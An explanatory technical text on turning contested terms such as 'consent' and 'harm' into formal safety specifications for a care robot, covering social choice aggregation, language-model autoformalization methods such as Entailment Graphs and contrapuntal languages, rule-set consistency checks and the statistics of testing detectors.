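A team whose members disagree about an atom can combine their answers with a formula, keep discussing it, or keep more than one version. Combining answers works best when people share a concept and disagree only about a number. Suppose five people say that ALMI should respect a refusal for 1, 2, 4, 10 and 30 minutes. The average is 9.4 minutes and the median is 4. If the last person had said 300, the average would rise to 63.4 and the median would stay at 4.

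Choosing a formula for combining people's views is a value judgement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about weighting people equally, weighting them by population, maximising the welfare of the worst-off and letting each user choose. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that developers who train language models on people's comparisons of answers usually assume that people share an intuition that statistics can recover. That assumption fails if people hold different values. The survey recommends social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, because it makes the assumptions behind each formula explicit.

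Compositional languages add a complication of their own. Suppose three people judge whether a patient consented, and all agree that consent means agreeing while informed and free:

| | Informed? | Free? | Consented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The team will conclude that the patient consented if it votes on each atom and lets the language combine the results, but that she did not if it votes on consent directly. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting method satisfying a few modest conditions can avoid every inconsistency of this kind. A compositional language always uses the result derived from the atoms, so a team that votes on atoms should show people the combined results before adopting them.

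People can also vote on complete definitions. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study how to turn individual consent into collective consent. Each person ranks the options and marks which are acceptable. The method then excludes indefensible options and leaves the choice among the rest to a later stage. Its simplest version keeps every option that at least half the people accept.

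A majority can use this rule to impose something that a minority strongly opposes. Dong and colleagues therefore consider a veto for groups of objectors. Let n be the number of people, s the number in the group, and b the share of all options that every member of the group prefers to the disputed one. Only people who find that option unacceptable can join. Under a *proportional veto*, the group blocks the option if

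b > 1 − s/n

Under the version that Dong and colleagues favour, the *approval-weighted* veto, the number of people who accept the option, a, takes the place of n. The group then blocks it if

b > 1 − s/a

Suppose ten people consider five definitions of "consent". Seven accept definition D and three reject it. If all three prefer the same four alternatives to D, b is 0.8. This exceeds the limits for both the proportional veto (0.7) and the approval-weighted veto (about 0.57), so they can block D under either. If they agree on only three alternatives, b is 0.6, and D survives the proportional veto but not the approval-weighted one. A majority vote would keep D in both cases.

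Dong and colleagues tested the rules on data from earlier studies. In one set, people ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical question and could flag any as unacceptable. In another, 301 people had stated how much eight features of a patient should count in allocating kidneys. The majority rule kept an option that the proportional veto would have blocked in 50 of 319 votes on AI answers and 37 of 60 simulated votes on kidney patients. In 52 of the votes on AI answers and all 60 on kidney patients, the proportional veto kept at least one option that most people rejected. The approval-weighted veto is guaranteed to block both kinds of option.

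These guarantees assume that people answer truthfully, and they depend on who writes the list of options. If somebody added five reworded copies of D that the three objectors dislike just as much, the four options they prefer to D would make up 40 per cent of the list instead of 80, and the objectors could no longer block D under either veto.

Discussion works better than a vote when people disagree because they have different cases in mind. If one doctor calls an amputation harmful and another doesn't, the first may be comparing the patient with her healthy self and the second with a patient who had no surgery. A conversation might quickly reveal this difference, which a vote would hide. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for public deliberation about AI systems, has participants produce a document of agreed definitions and a log of the arguments for and against each judgement.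 The log would be particularly useful for an atom, because an engineer who later wants to simplify the definition could look up why an exception exists.

ARIA funds six teams to do this kind of work under TA1.4, the strand on how the technology should fit into society. Ammann would count the work a success if specifications reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Markus Brill's team works on social choice and produced the work on collective consent. Edelman and Lowe, of the moral graph study, are working on better formal models of society. Aviv Ovadya's AI & Democracy Foundation designs public deliberations that define formal safety specifications. The foundation's page *Adoption* also describes a project on "case law" for AI, in which public input would take a form inspired by judicial practice. That might suit atoms well, since courts have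 refined words like "consent" case by case for centuries. The page lists aims but no results so far.

Discussion can't resolve some disagreements about what an atom means, and then it can be best to keep several versions under different names. For example, legal standards for what a patient must know differ between countries, so a single definition of "informed" would be wrong somewhere. A single rule can also use more than one version. If two groups can't agree on what harm is, the robot can stop when an action counts as harm under either definition. If they can't agree on what consent is, the robot should be cautious and go ahead only if the user has consented under both definitions.

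Keeping several versions of an atom multiplies the number of interpretations. If ten atoms have two versions each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 interpretations, and a design that is safe under one may be unsafe under another. A computer can check them all, but people will struggle to review that many, so it makes sense to keep separate versions only where the choice between them changes what the robot does.

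## Translating natural language into formal specifications with AI

RAINCOAT used a language model to relate atoms that people had already named. *Autoformalization* requires more of the model, which must write a formula from a sentence in ordinary language. To do this, it has to recover the sentence's logical structure, such as what triggers what, in which order, and with which exceptions, and specify what the terms refer to. Programs have become good at recovering the structure, but most of the published successes come from fields where somebody had already specified much of what the terms refer to.

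### Structure and terms

NASA's requirements tool FRET does only the first job, without using a language model. Engineers write each requirement in a restricted English called FRETish, and an algorithm translates it into temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until". Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, extended the tool to requirements about probabilities and tested the translations on more than 7,000 randomly generated models. The tests showed that the team, who know these logics well, had mistakenly used an operator that imposed no requirement if a mode of operation never ended.

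One requirement in their industrial case study is that a detector on an aircraft must notice an obstruction on the runway before the aircraft gets too close to it. In FRETish, once an obstruction appears, the detector must, with a probability above 0.9999, "before unsafe_sep_distance satisfy incursionDetected". The tool gives "before" an exact meaning, but the formula doesn't specify how many metres unsafe_sep_distance stands for. In the original English, the required probability is "greater than 0.99%", which a detector that works one time in fifty would satisfy. Presumably somebody noticed the slip and typed 0.9999, but the algorithm would have translated either number. Mavridou and colleagues spent about 30 hours discussing 21 formulas with the company to confirm that they meant what its engineers intended.

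Language models accept unrestricted English, so users don't have to learn FRETish. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) reviewed 35 papers and found the models more reliable on short assertions about one point in a program than on complete contracts. Researchers also tend to supply the terms. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026), a model translated 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine using a fixed list of 85 variables. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a tool that turns programmers' English comments into checkable assertions whose atoms are functions the program already contains, such as size(). With a fairly small model, Monty raised the share of correct answers from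 75 to 91.6 per cent on one set of tasks and from 64 to 85 per cent on another. These are good results, but size() already had both a definition and a detector, since running it returns the size.

Everyday requests are harder to formalize because they can be ambiguous. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of asking a program to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One user expects [1, 2, 3, 4], while another expects [1, 3, 4] because 2 is a duplicate and every copy should be removed. Lahiri uses "autoformalization" only for text that is already complete, and "intent formalization" for requests like this one, where the translator also has to find out what the user meant. Sentences about harm and consent also need intent formalization.

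### Sufficient and necessary formulas

Let I be the set of situations a person intends to allow, and F the set that a formula allows. The formula is *sufficient* if it allows only what was intended (F ⊆ I) and *necessary* if it allows everything that was intended (I ⊆ F). If both hold, the formula is equivalent to the intent. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu et al., 2026) calls a sufficient formula "sound" and a necessary one "complete". Lahiri uses these two words the other way round.

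Lahiri discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong". It requires everything in the result to occur in both lists and nothing to occur twice. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], suppose the user wants 2 and 3 in either order:

| Formula | Results it allows | Sufficient? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
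| GPT-4's version | [], [2], [3], [2, 3], [3, 2] | No | Yes |
| All common elements and nothing else, no repeats | [2, 3], [3, 2] | Yes | Yes |
| The same, in ascending order | [2, 3] | Yes | No |

A function that always returned an empty list would satisfy GPT-4's version.

A formula can be useful without being equivalent to the intent. Acar and Goldweber (2026) point out in *Safe Autoformalization* that a rule someone enforces should be sufficient, so that nothing that passes the check violates the intent. If the formula is instead an assumption about another party's system, it should be necessary, so that the intent guarantees everything assumed.

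The safe direction for an atom depends on its position in the rule. "Harm → stop" gets stricter as "harm" covers more, so a cautious author wants a necessary formula for harm, which covers every real case and possibly others. "Proceed → consent" gets stricter as "consent" covers less, so the author wants a sufficient formula for consent.

No program can check either property against the intent itself. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, compares one formula with another. Someone would have to write I as a formula before a solver could compare F with it, and that formula would need the same check.

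Researchers use indirect evidence instead, and it can be weak. Consistency, for example, is a poor guide. Hall and Eiers altered their dialysis requirements one at a time, and the set remained consistent after each of the 64 changes. One change reversed a requirement that the machine disconnect the patient and sound an alarm if the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C. A second kind of evidence is the round trip, in which a model translates a formula into English and then back into logic. All 64 original formulas passed this test, but a misread formula can also pass if the round trip reproduces the misreading. Hall and Eiers say that their checks don't directly measure faithfulness to the intent.

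### Entailment Graphs

Acar and Goldweber, who work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), gave up on finding the equivalent formula and looked for formulas that are certainly on the safe side. Their method has five steps:

1. *Candidates.* A language model writes several formulas for the sentence, usually ten.
2. *Order.* A solver merges equivalent formulas and draws an arrow from u to v whenever u entails v but v doesn't entail u. The result is the *Entailment Graph*, with the strictest formulas at the top. The method also adds "false" above them all and "true" below.
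3. *Search down.* Starting from "false", the search tries to move to more lenient formulas. Before it moves from u to v, it asks a language model about the situations that v allows and u doesn't, written v ∧ ¬u. Does the sentence hold in all of them?
4. *Search up.* Starting from "true", a second search tries to move to stricter formulas. Before it moves from v to u, it asks whether the sentence guarantees what u adds, written v → u.
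5. *Residue.* The solver works out what lies between the places where the two searches stopped.

The model also receives the *context*, a description of the setting in which the sentence applies. It has to judge a whole formula against the sentence only on the first step out of "false" or "true". On other steps, the question about v ∧ ¬u is enough, because any other situation that v allows satisfies u and was covered by an earlier step. Acar and Goldweber checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

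The most lenient formulas that the downward search reaches form the *sufficient frontier*. The strictest ones that the upward search reaches form the *necessary frontier*. Write φ↓ for the first group joined by "or" and φ↑ for the second joined by "and". Every situation then falls into one of three classes. If φ↓ holds, the situation satisfies the sentence. If φ↑ fails, it violates the sentence. The rest is the *ambiguity residue*:

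φ↑ ∧ ¬φ↓ ∧ context

Because the residue is a formula, an author can see from it which situations are undecided, whereas an uncertainty score would give only a number.

Acar and Goldweber's running example is the sentence "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model might offer four readings of it:

- *Certificate and token:* both sides present certificates, and the request carries a signed token that authorises payments.
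- *Certificate and address:* both sides present certificates, and the request comes from an approved network address.
- *Certificate:* both sides present certificates.
- *Credential:* the request carries any valid credential, such as a key, a token or a certificate.

The first two are the strictest, and neither entails the other. Each entails "certificate", which entails "credential".

Suppose the service handles card payments on an open network, where no list of addresses covers every legitimate customer. It must also follow an industry standard that requires proof of authorisation specifically for payments. The solver rules out "certificate and address", since no such service could exist here. In the downward search, the model accepts "certificate and token" but rejects dropping the token, because of the standard. In the upward search, it accepts "credential", then "certificate", then "certificate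 and token". The two searches meet, so the residue is empty and the sentence has one meaning in this context.

Suppose a regulator requires two independent layers of authentication. The downward search accepts both two-layer readings and can't relax either. The upward search stops at "certificate" because the regulator requires a second layer without specifying which. The residue contains services that combine certificates with some other second layer, such as a one-time code, and the author has to say whether those services are acceptable.

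One of the answers in this second context looks wrong. A service that required a token and an approved address, but no certificates, would also have two layers. If that service is acceptable, the sentence doesn't guarantee certificates, and the upward search should have stopped earlier. Enforcing either two-layer reading would still be safe. But a customer who relied on the necessary frontier would expect certificates that the service might not use, and the method would classify an acceptable service as a violation.

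A longer version of the example adds a fifth reading, which requires a credential only on requests that arrive. On a trusted internal network, the downward search stops at "credential" and the upward search stops at this conditional reading. A new service with no authentication configured and no network connection yet falls between the two. No request has reached it, so it is vacuously true that every request that reached it was authenticated. It is unclear whether such a service complies, and few people would think to ask.

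### Results on cloud rules

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 rules for configuring AWS services. For 44 of them, all the candidates turned out to be equivalent. For the other 20, an expert compared the chosen formula with a reference, after deploying conforming and violating configurations to AWS to see what each rule really admits. A formula counted as unsafe if it let a violation through:

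| Method | Matches reference | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment Graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Self-consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Same model, no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Majority vote takes the largest group of equivalent candidate formulas. In self-consistency, a language model is given all the candidates and picks the one most consistent with the others. Majority vote was unsafe in 25 per cent of cases and self-consistency in 10 per cent. Majority vote failed, for example, on a rule that every method in a web interface must have logging enabled. The largest group, with four of the ten candidates, accepted an interface with no methods, and only three candidates required at least one method. AWS treats an interface without logging as a violation, so those three were correct.

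For the last row of the table, the same language model judged each candidate as a whole, without the graph. It was unsafe in five cases and rejected every candidate in six more, although a correct one was available. The model is evidently much better at judging the difference between two neighbouring formulas than at judging a complete formula against a sentence.

With only twenty cases, a method that failed 14 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of showing no failures. Acar and Goldweber therefore ran a larger study on 152 statements, taken from the same rules and altered versions of them. A language model flagged suspicious results, and people inspected those by hand. In three cases the model had given a wrong answer and the selected formula was unsafe. Two of these came from one rule about encrypting data in transit, where the formula accepted the setting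 "enabled" as well as "ENABLED". AWS recognises only the capitalised form, so the lowercase setting would leave the data unencrypted.

In ten other cases no candidate was strict enough, but the program returned one anyway. In the theory, the search starts with a question about whether the strictest candidates are sufficient, but the program skips that question and assumes they are. Acar and Goldweber treat these ten cases as abstentions and report a safety figure of at least 149 out of 152. The program did return formulas in these cases, and counting them as failures lowers the figure to 139. That is a maximum, because nobody inspected the results that the model hadn't flagged.

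If every "yes" from the language model is correct, the selected formula is guaranteed to be sufficient, however poor the candidates are. A wrong "no" only makes the formula stricter than necessary. Acar and Goldweber checked 30 of the "yes" answers against the expert's formulas and found that 22 were right and one was wrong. The solver couldn't decide the other seven. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the candidates, answered the questions and flagged the suspicious results, so a single misreading could pass through all three stages. When all ten candidates agree, the program doesn't have the model check whether the shared formula is sufficient.

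Caution alone is also easy to achieve. Joining all the candidates with "and" would have passed the solver's version of the safety test in all 152 cases, and "false" is a sufficient condition for any sentence. The method's main merit is that it matched the reference in 18 cases out of 20 while staying safe.

### Errors that samples share

Majority voting relies on correct answers agreeing with each other and wrong answers differing. Dai and colleagues give an example where this fails, from the programming benchmark HumanEval. In task 135, a program must return the last position in a list where an element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. The researchers asked the language model Qwen3.6-Flash for a formal specification 30 times. Five samples were correct, but eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 for every list, so voting selects the faulty specification.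 For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the right answer is 1, counting positions from 0, but the faulty specification would also accept a program that returned −1. More samples wouldn't help, because at these rates 3,000 of them would include about 800 with the shared mistake and 500 correct ones.

Dai and colleagues try to avoid such errors by making the model write the specification in two different languages. They cut ten of the model's attempts into fragments and use the fragments as the vocabulary of two new languages. Both languages can express all ten attempts, but never with the same tree structure. For "if p then q", one language might have a single word for "if p then …" and another for q, which gives a tree with two nodes. The other might have separate words for "if … then …", p and q, which gives three. The model then writes ten specifications in each language, and the method accepts a specification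 only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language. Dai and colleagues call the two languages *contrapuntal*, after counterpoint in music, where independent melodies fit together.

They tested this with two inexpensive models, one of them in two modes, on HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench:

| | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of wrong specifications that share the error, one language | 25.2% | 10.1% |
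| The same, across two languages | 21.9% | 5.7% |
| Buggy programs rejected, best other method | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| Buggy programs rejected, two languages | 98.6% | 96.2% |
| Tasks with an accepted specification, voting | 73.3% | 48.8% |
| Tasks with an accepted specification, two languages | 29.8% | 8.8% |

The figures for buggy programs cover only accepted specifications that also passed the test for being necessary. Compared with the strongest alternative, the share of accepted specifications that were correct rose in relative terms by 12 per cent on HumanEval+ and 43 per cent on LiveCodeBench. With GPT-5.4 mini on HumanEval+, for instance, the share rose from 42 per cent under voting to 52 per cent, so nearly half of the specifications the method accepted were still wrong.

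The method returns no specification for most tasks, which is defensible because a wrong specification can let a buggy program through, while a missing one only leaves the work undone. Voting accepted a specification for 73 per cent of the HumanEval+ tasks, but only 39 per cent had a correct one among the first attempts, so voting must often have accepted a wrong one. However, the drop in shared errors on HumanEval+ is small, from 25 to 22 per cent, and part of the gain probably comes from being selective. In most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, none of the model's original attempts had been right. Both languages take their words from the same attempts, so an idea missing from all of them is missing from both vocabularies.

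A disagreement between the languages can be more useful than an accepted answer because it can expose a gap in the description. Task 154 is to check whether one word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another, but the description doesn't cover an empty word. Eight of ten specifications in one language returned "false" for the empty word, while all ten in the other returned "true". Plain sampling had favoured "true" by 13 to 2, so a vote would have hidden the question. With the disagreement visible, a user can settle it quickly.

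### Misformalization in mathematics

Language models have made many mistakes in formalizing mathematics, which should be the easy case because its terms already have exact definitions. Acar and Goldweber cite a 2022 study in which a model correctly formalized 25.3 per cent of competition problems, and a 2025 study that reported at most 45.1 per cent on undergraduate mathematics. Both studies predate the current models, which are much stronger.

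A translation into the proof assistant Lean can look correct and still be wrong. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement "n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n" looks true but is false in Lean, because the left side equals 1 when n = 0. A mistake can also make a theorem too easy to prove. If the translator writes a condition that no number meets, such as a natural number being less than zero, Lean will accept a valid proof of any conclusion about such a number, even if the proof has no bearing on the original problem.

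Even a minus sign can have a formal definition that differs from its usual meaning. A mathematician who suspects this can look up the definition in Lean's library, compare it with the textbook, and add the missing condition, but there is no such library for "consent".

### "The patient has consented"

Suppose a hospital wants the rule "enrol a patient in a trial only if she has consented", and some patients in the trial will get a placebo. Treat the atom like the payment sentence, with four candidates:

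- *Yes:* she said yes and hasn't withdrawn.
- *Told:* as above, and somebody told her that she might get a placebo.
- *Understood:* as "told", and she could explain this back in her own words.
- *Independent:* as "told", and the person who asked her isn't treating her.

The solver orders these easily, and this step involves no moral judgement. "Understood" and "independent" each entail "told", which entails "yes", so the graph has the same shape as the one for payments.

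The first question in the downward search is whether "understood" is sufficient for consent. This reading includes a patient who understood everything but said yes to her own doctor because she feared he would otherwise neglect her. The step from "understood" to "told" raises the question of whether patients have consented if they heard the explanation and said yes but can't explain it back. Even though all the facts about these patients are known, whoever answers must make a moral judgement about whether they have consented. The upward search has the same problem. Whether consent guarantees that somebody told the patient about the placebo depends on whether she may say "spare me the details" and still consent.

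Suppose three people answer in place of the language model. Dora thinks telling the patient is enough. Emil thinks the patient must also understand. Fay agrees with Emil but thinks someone other than the patient's own doctor must ask.

| | Dora | Emil | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient frontier | Told | Understood | None |
| Necessary frontier | Told | Understood | Understood, independent |
| Residue | Empty | Empty | Patients who meet both conditions |

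Dora and Emil get different formulas, yet each gets an empty residue, which the method treats as proof that the sentence is unambiguous. The residue contains what one respondent left open, so it can't show that two confident respondents disagree. A language model is one such respondent, and asking it five times, as Acar and Goldweber do, tests only whether it gives the same answer each time.

None of the four candidates is strict enough for Fay, and under the theory, the search should report that. With its shortcut, the actual program would skip the question and return one of the two strictest candidates, both of which admit patients who, in her view, have not consented.

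The guarantee requires every "yes" to be correct. That condition is clear for AWS rules, because an engineer can deploy a configuration and see whether the data travels encrypted. For consent, whether an answer is correct depends on what someone takes consent to be. The theorem holds under both Dora's reading and Emil's, so it doesn't determine which reading is right.

It would be better to put these questions to people. The study of 20 AWS rules needed only 111 questions, between five and six per rule, each describing a particular kind of case. Lahiri reports encouraging evidence from TiCoder, which shows programmers concrete examples on which rival versions of a program differ. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 per cent. A hospital could put its handful of questions to an ethics committee and some former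 patients. If they split as Dora, Emil and Fay do, the hospital could require both that the patient understands and that an independent person asks for consent. All three would accept that as sufficient, but the hospital would turn away some patients who, according to Dora and Emil, have validly consented.

This cautious compromise works because the rule uses consent only to permit something. ALMI's original fall rule, R3, instead requires a call for help if the user assents and forbids one if she doesn't. Under R3, a formula for assent that is too strict leaves people on the floor, and one that is too lenient overrides their refusals. This is another reason to define "refuses" separately.

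The benchmark figures all measure how well a method recovers a meaning that somebody had already fixed. HumanEval comes with reference programs. Monty's evaluation had reference formulas, and a program with access to them answered Monty's questions in place of a user. The AWS study had an expert and a live system. The figures therefore can't be carried over to "consent" or "harm" until people have supplied verdicts on cases to test against. Agreement between samples is also weaker evidence of a correct translation for such atoms. Language models learn from much the same text and may well reproduce the same textbook view of consent. If none of the first attempts mentions pressure from a doctor, two contrapuntal languages will agree on a formula that ignores it.

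The solver's ordering and the discovery that two readings differ on a specific case do carry over, because neither needs a reference answer. A developer can still lose both by letting the model resolve an ambiguity before a person sees it. Hall and Eiers found that their model translated 12 of the 64 dialysis requirements in more than one way. One requirement set a threshold for flows of 0 to 200 millilitres a minute and another for 200 to 400, so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. They had the model reword all 12 until its translations agreed, and then gave the new wording to the user for review. An engineer can check a boundary at 200 millilitres a minute in seconds. But if a model reworded "has consented" as "was told about the placebo and said yes", its translations would also agree. A reviewer who saw only the new wording would have no reason to suspect that Emil and Fay would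 object.

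## Testing whether an atom means what its authors intend

A hospital that defines "consented" as "was told about the placebo and said yes" has no reference definition to check against, but it can still collect evidence. One source is *agreed cases*, situations on which nearly everyone gives the same verdict, such as a forged signature. A definition that gets one of them wrong needs repair, but getting them right is weak evidence for the definition, since rival definitions usually agree on easy cases. Dora, Emil and Fay disagreed about the placebo trial, but all three would deny that a forged signature is consent.

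*Expert review* can catch a wider range of problems. A lawyer who reads the definition may notice at once that it leaves out pressure from the patient's own doctor. But the lawyer has to understand the formula. When Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of temporal-logic rules would keep a game character safe and let it finish its task, the average participant was right 45 per cent of the time.

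A single *counterexample* can refute a definition. ALMI treated "not humanAssents" as a refusal, but the unconscious user on the floor had neither assented nor refused. Software can find candidate counterexamples by looking for situations where two definitions differ, as Entailment Graphs do, but a person still has to judge them. If nobody finds a counterexample, how much that supports the definition depends on how hard they looked.

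*Observed consequences* are available only after deployment, but they include situations that nobody imagined. If ALMI calls for help and the user complains the next day that she had said no, the engineers have found a fault in either the definition or the detector. Such records miss some errors more often than others, since a patient the hospital wrongly enrolled may complain, while one it wrongly turned away probably never finds out. Hindsight also distorts them, because a patient who suffered a side effect may sincerely remember agreeing to less than she did.

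### Automated checks on a set of rules

Some faults show up without any verdicts from people. LEGOS-SLEEC looks for four kinds, which Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) define in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*. Write L(Rules) for the set of all possible histories that obey every rule. The checks ask how this set changes when a rule goes, and whether it overlaps with histories that people want or fear. Here are three rules for a robot that helps people dress, adapted from the paper:

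> D1: when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed

> D2: when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 10 minutes

> D3: when SupportCalled then LeaveUser within 15 minutes

| Check | There is a problem if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A rule's trigger occurs in no history in L(Rules) | Someone adds "when OpenCurtainRequest then not OpenCurtain within 40 minutes", so a request from a dressed user always breaks a rule |
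| Redundancy | L(Rules without r) ⊆ L(Rules) | Someone adds "when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 20 minutes", which D2 already guarantees |
| Insufficiency | L(Rules) contains a history that somebody has listed as a concern | The robot opens the curtains on an undressed user |
| Over-restrictiveness | L(Rules) contains no history that achieves a listed purpose | The robot should stay with a fallen user for 30 minutes, but D2 and D3 make it leave within 25 |

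In SLEEC, "unless underDressed" only cancels the duty to open the curtains, so the robot may still open them. This insufficiency in D1 is easy to miss because an author who writes the clause probably believes that it protects the user's privacy.

A subtler conflict check looks for a history that breaks no rule up to some moment, but for which every possible continuation breaks at least one. ALMI's rules about falls and smoke alarms conflicted in this way.

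Feng and colleagues reported 62 problems in the participants' 233 rules from the early trial of LEGOS-SLEEC, but Kolyakov and colleagues later reported 40 for what appears to be the same set.

Two of the checks are limited by the lists that people give them. A set of rules can be insufficient in many ways, but the tool will report only those that match a listed concern. The check for over-restrictiveness is also very easy to pass, since it requires only one permitted history. If a detector for consent rejected 95 per cent of the patients who had agreed, the rest could still be treated, so the rules would pass.

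### A consistent set with every atom misread

Suppose the authors rewrite their rules like this:

> when OpenCurtainRequest and underDressed then not OpenCurtain within 5 minutes

> when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 10 minutes

> when UserFallen then not LeaveUser within 30 minutes

No two of these rules can conflict, because the only action they require is calling support and none of them forbids it. None is redundant. Together they prevent the robot from abandoning a fallen user or opening the curtains straight after an undressed user asks, and they still let it open them for a dressed one. The set therefore passes every check against those concerns and that purpose. Then the engineers build the detectors from the names alone:

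| Atom | What the authors meant | What the engineers built |
|---|---|---|
| underDressed | Wearing too little for the neighbours to see | Wearing too little for the temperature of the room |
| UserFallen | On the floor after a fall | Lying down anywhere |
| SupportCalled | A person has answered the call | The robot has dialled the number |
| LeaveUser | The robot goes out of earshot | The robot drives out of the flat |

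On a hot day, this robot opens the curtains while the user is in her underwear. It dials emergency support when she goes to bed, but does nothing if she falls and ends up sitting against a wall. If she is lying on the floor, it may dial a busy number and shut itself in the kitchen without breaking any rule. The checker gives the same clean report for both columns of the table because it treats the names as what Feng and colleagues call "uninterpreted constants".

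Axioms that relate atoms can help here, though mostly after deployment. "inBed forbids UserFallen" is consistent with the three rules, so adding it would not change the checker's report. But on the first night, the engineers would see both atoms true at once in the robot's log and know that at least one detector was wrong.

### Which way an atom should err

No detector for consent will be perfect, so its authors have to decide which mistakes they prefer. In the rule "do not treat unless the patient consents", the atom should err towards "no", because a false "yes" leads to surgery on someone who never agreed, while a false "no" usually means that the doctor has to ask again. An atom that triggers a protection should err towards "yes". In "when UserFallen then SupportCalled", for example, a false "yes" wastes a phone call, while a false "no" leaves someone on the floor.

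If the detector produces a probability, the authors' preference determines the threshold for reporting. Suppose the authors consider an unauthorised treatment 99 times as bad as a needless delay. If the probability that a patient has consented is p, treating has an expected loss of 99(1 − p) and waiting has an expected loss of p, so the detector should report consent only if p is above 0.99. If they consider a missed fall 99 times as bad as a needless call, it should report a fall whenever the probability is above 0.01.

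Whether a cautious author defines an atom narrowly or broadly depends on how many "not"s apply to it once each "if" is rewritten using "not" and "or". Each "not" reverses the effect of broadening an atom, while "and" and "or" preserve it, so broadening makes a rule more lenient if the number of "not"s is even and stricter if it is odd. A cautious author therefore uses a narrow version of the atom in the even case and a broad version in the odd one. For example, "if the robot treats, the patient consents" is equivalent to "the robot does not treat, or the patient consents". No "not" applies to "consents", so the author defines it narrowly. "If the user has fallen, the robot calls" is equivalent to "the user has not fallen, or the robot calls". One "not" applies to "fallen", so the author defines it broadly.

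An atom's name can contain an implicit negation. If the atom is "refuses" and the rule is "treat only if the patient does not refuse", the detector should err towards "yes", even though the rule serves much the same purpose as before. An engineer who tunes a detector without seeing the rules can't tell which way it should err.

Testing an atom is harder when teams reuse it. A team that wrote "if harm, then stop" will have defined "harm" broadly. Another team may take the same atom from the library for the rule "override a refusal only if harm would otherwise follow". Neither team has made a mistake on its own terms, but the broad definition lets the robot override people too often.

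A single rule can use an atom in both ways too. Write *u* for "the user is undressed" and *o* for "the robot opens the curtains when asked":

(¬u → o) ∧ (u → ¬o)

The rule protects the user's autonomy when she is dressed and her privacy when she isn't. Let *u⁻* be a narrow version, "clearly undressed", and *u⁺* a broad one, "possibly undressed". Applying the cautious choice to each half gives

(¬u⁻ → o) ∧ (u⁺ → ¬o)

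A user in a dressing gown is possibly but not clearly undressed, so the robot must open the curtains and must not open them. Being cautious in both directions produces a contradiction in exactly the doubtful cases. The reverse choice, (¬u⁺ → o) ∧ (u⁻ → ¬o), avoids the contradiction by leaving the robot free to do either. The author can then add a third rule for those cases, such as asking the user whether she minds. The only alternative is to define "undressed" exactly, which would require deciding whether someone in a dressing gown counts.

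*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general case for checking AI systems against specifications and world models. One of its strategies is to use conditions that are sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as requiring that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world. That condition might well be safe, but it would rule out a care robot altogether.

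### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose a specification has ten atoms, each right in 99 per cent of situations. If their errors are independent, all ten are right in 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4 per cent of situations. The specification itself may be right slightly more often, because a wrong atom doesn't always change the result. For example, if the user is distressed, "harm or distress" is true even if the harm detector is wrong.

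The figure of 90.4 per cent assumes that errors are independent, but that assumption does little harm here. If the errors never coincide, all ten atoms are right 90 per cent of the time. If they always coincide, the figure is 99 per cent. Correlation matters far more when engineers rely on one detector to catch another's mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two redundant components, each with a failure rate of at most 1/n, have a combined rate of at most 1/n² if their failures are independent. Two fall detectors that each miss 1 per cent of falls would then both miss one fall in 10,000. If all their misses come from power cuts that disable both, they both miss one in 100, the same as one detector alone.

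Errors also build up over time. A robot that consults an atom 1,000 times, with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of error each time, has a 37 per cent chance of making no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same formula, (1 − ε)ⁿ, for a world model that has probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps.

An atom's authors can estimate its error rate by testing it on random cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent with n = 3,000 gives p ≈ 0.1 per cent. An atom with a higher error rate would show at least one error in more than 95 per cent of tests of 3,000 cases. This bound on p is approximately 3/n, so a bound of 0.01 per cent needs about 30,000 cases with no errors.

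Informal versions of this argument tend to overstate what a failure-free run shows. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car completes a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that failed at exactly that rate would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure. For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million miles, the car would need to complete three million miles without a failure.

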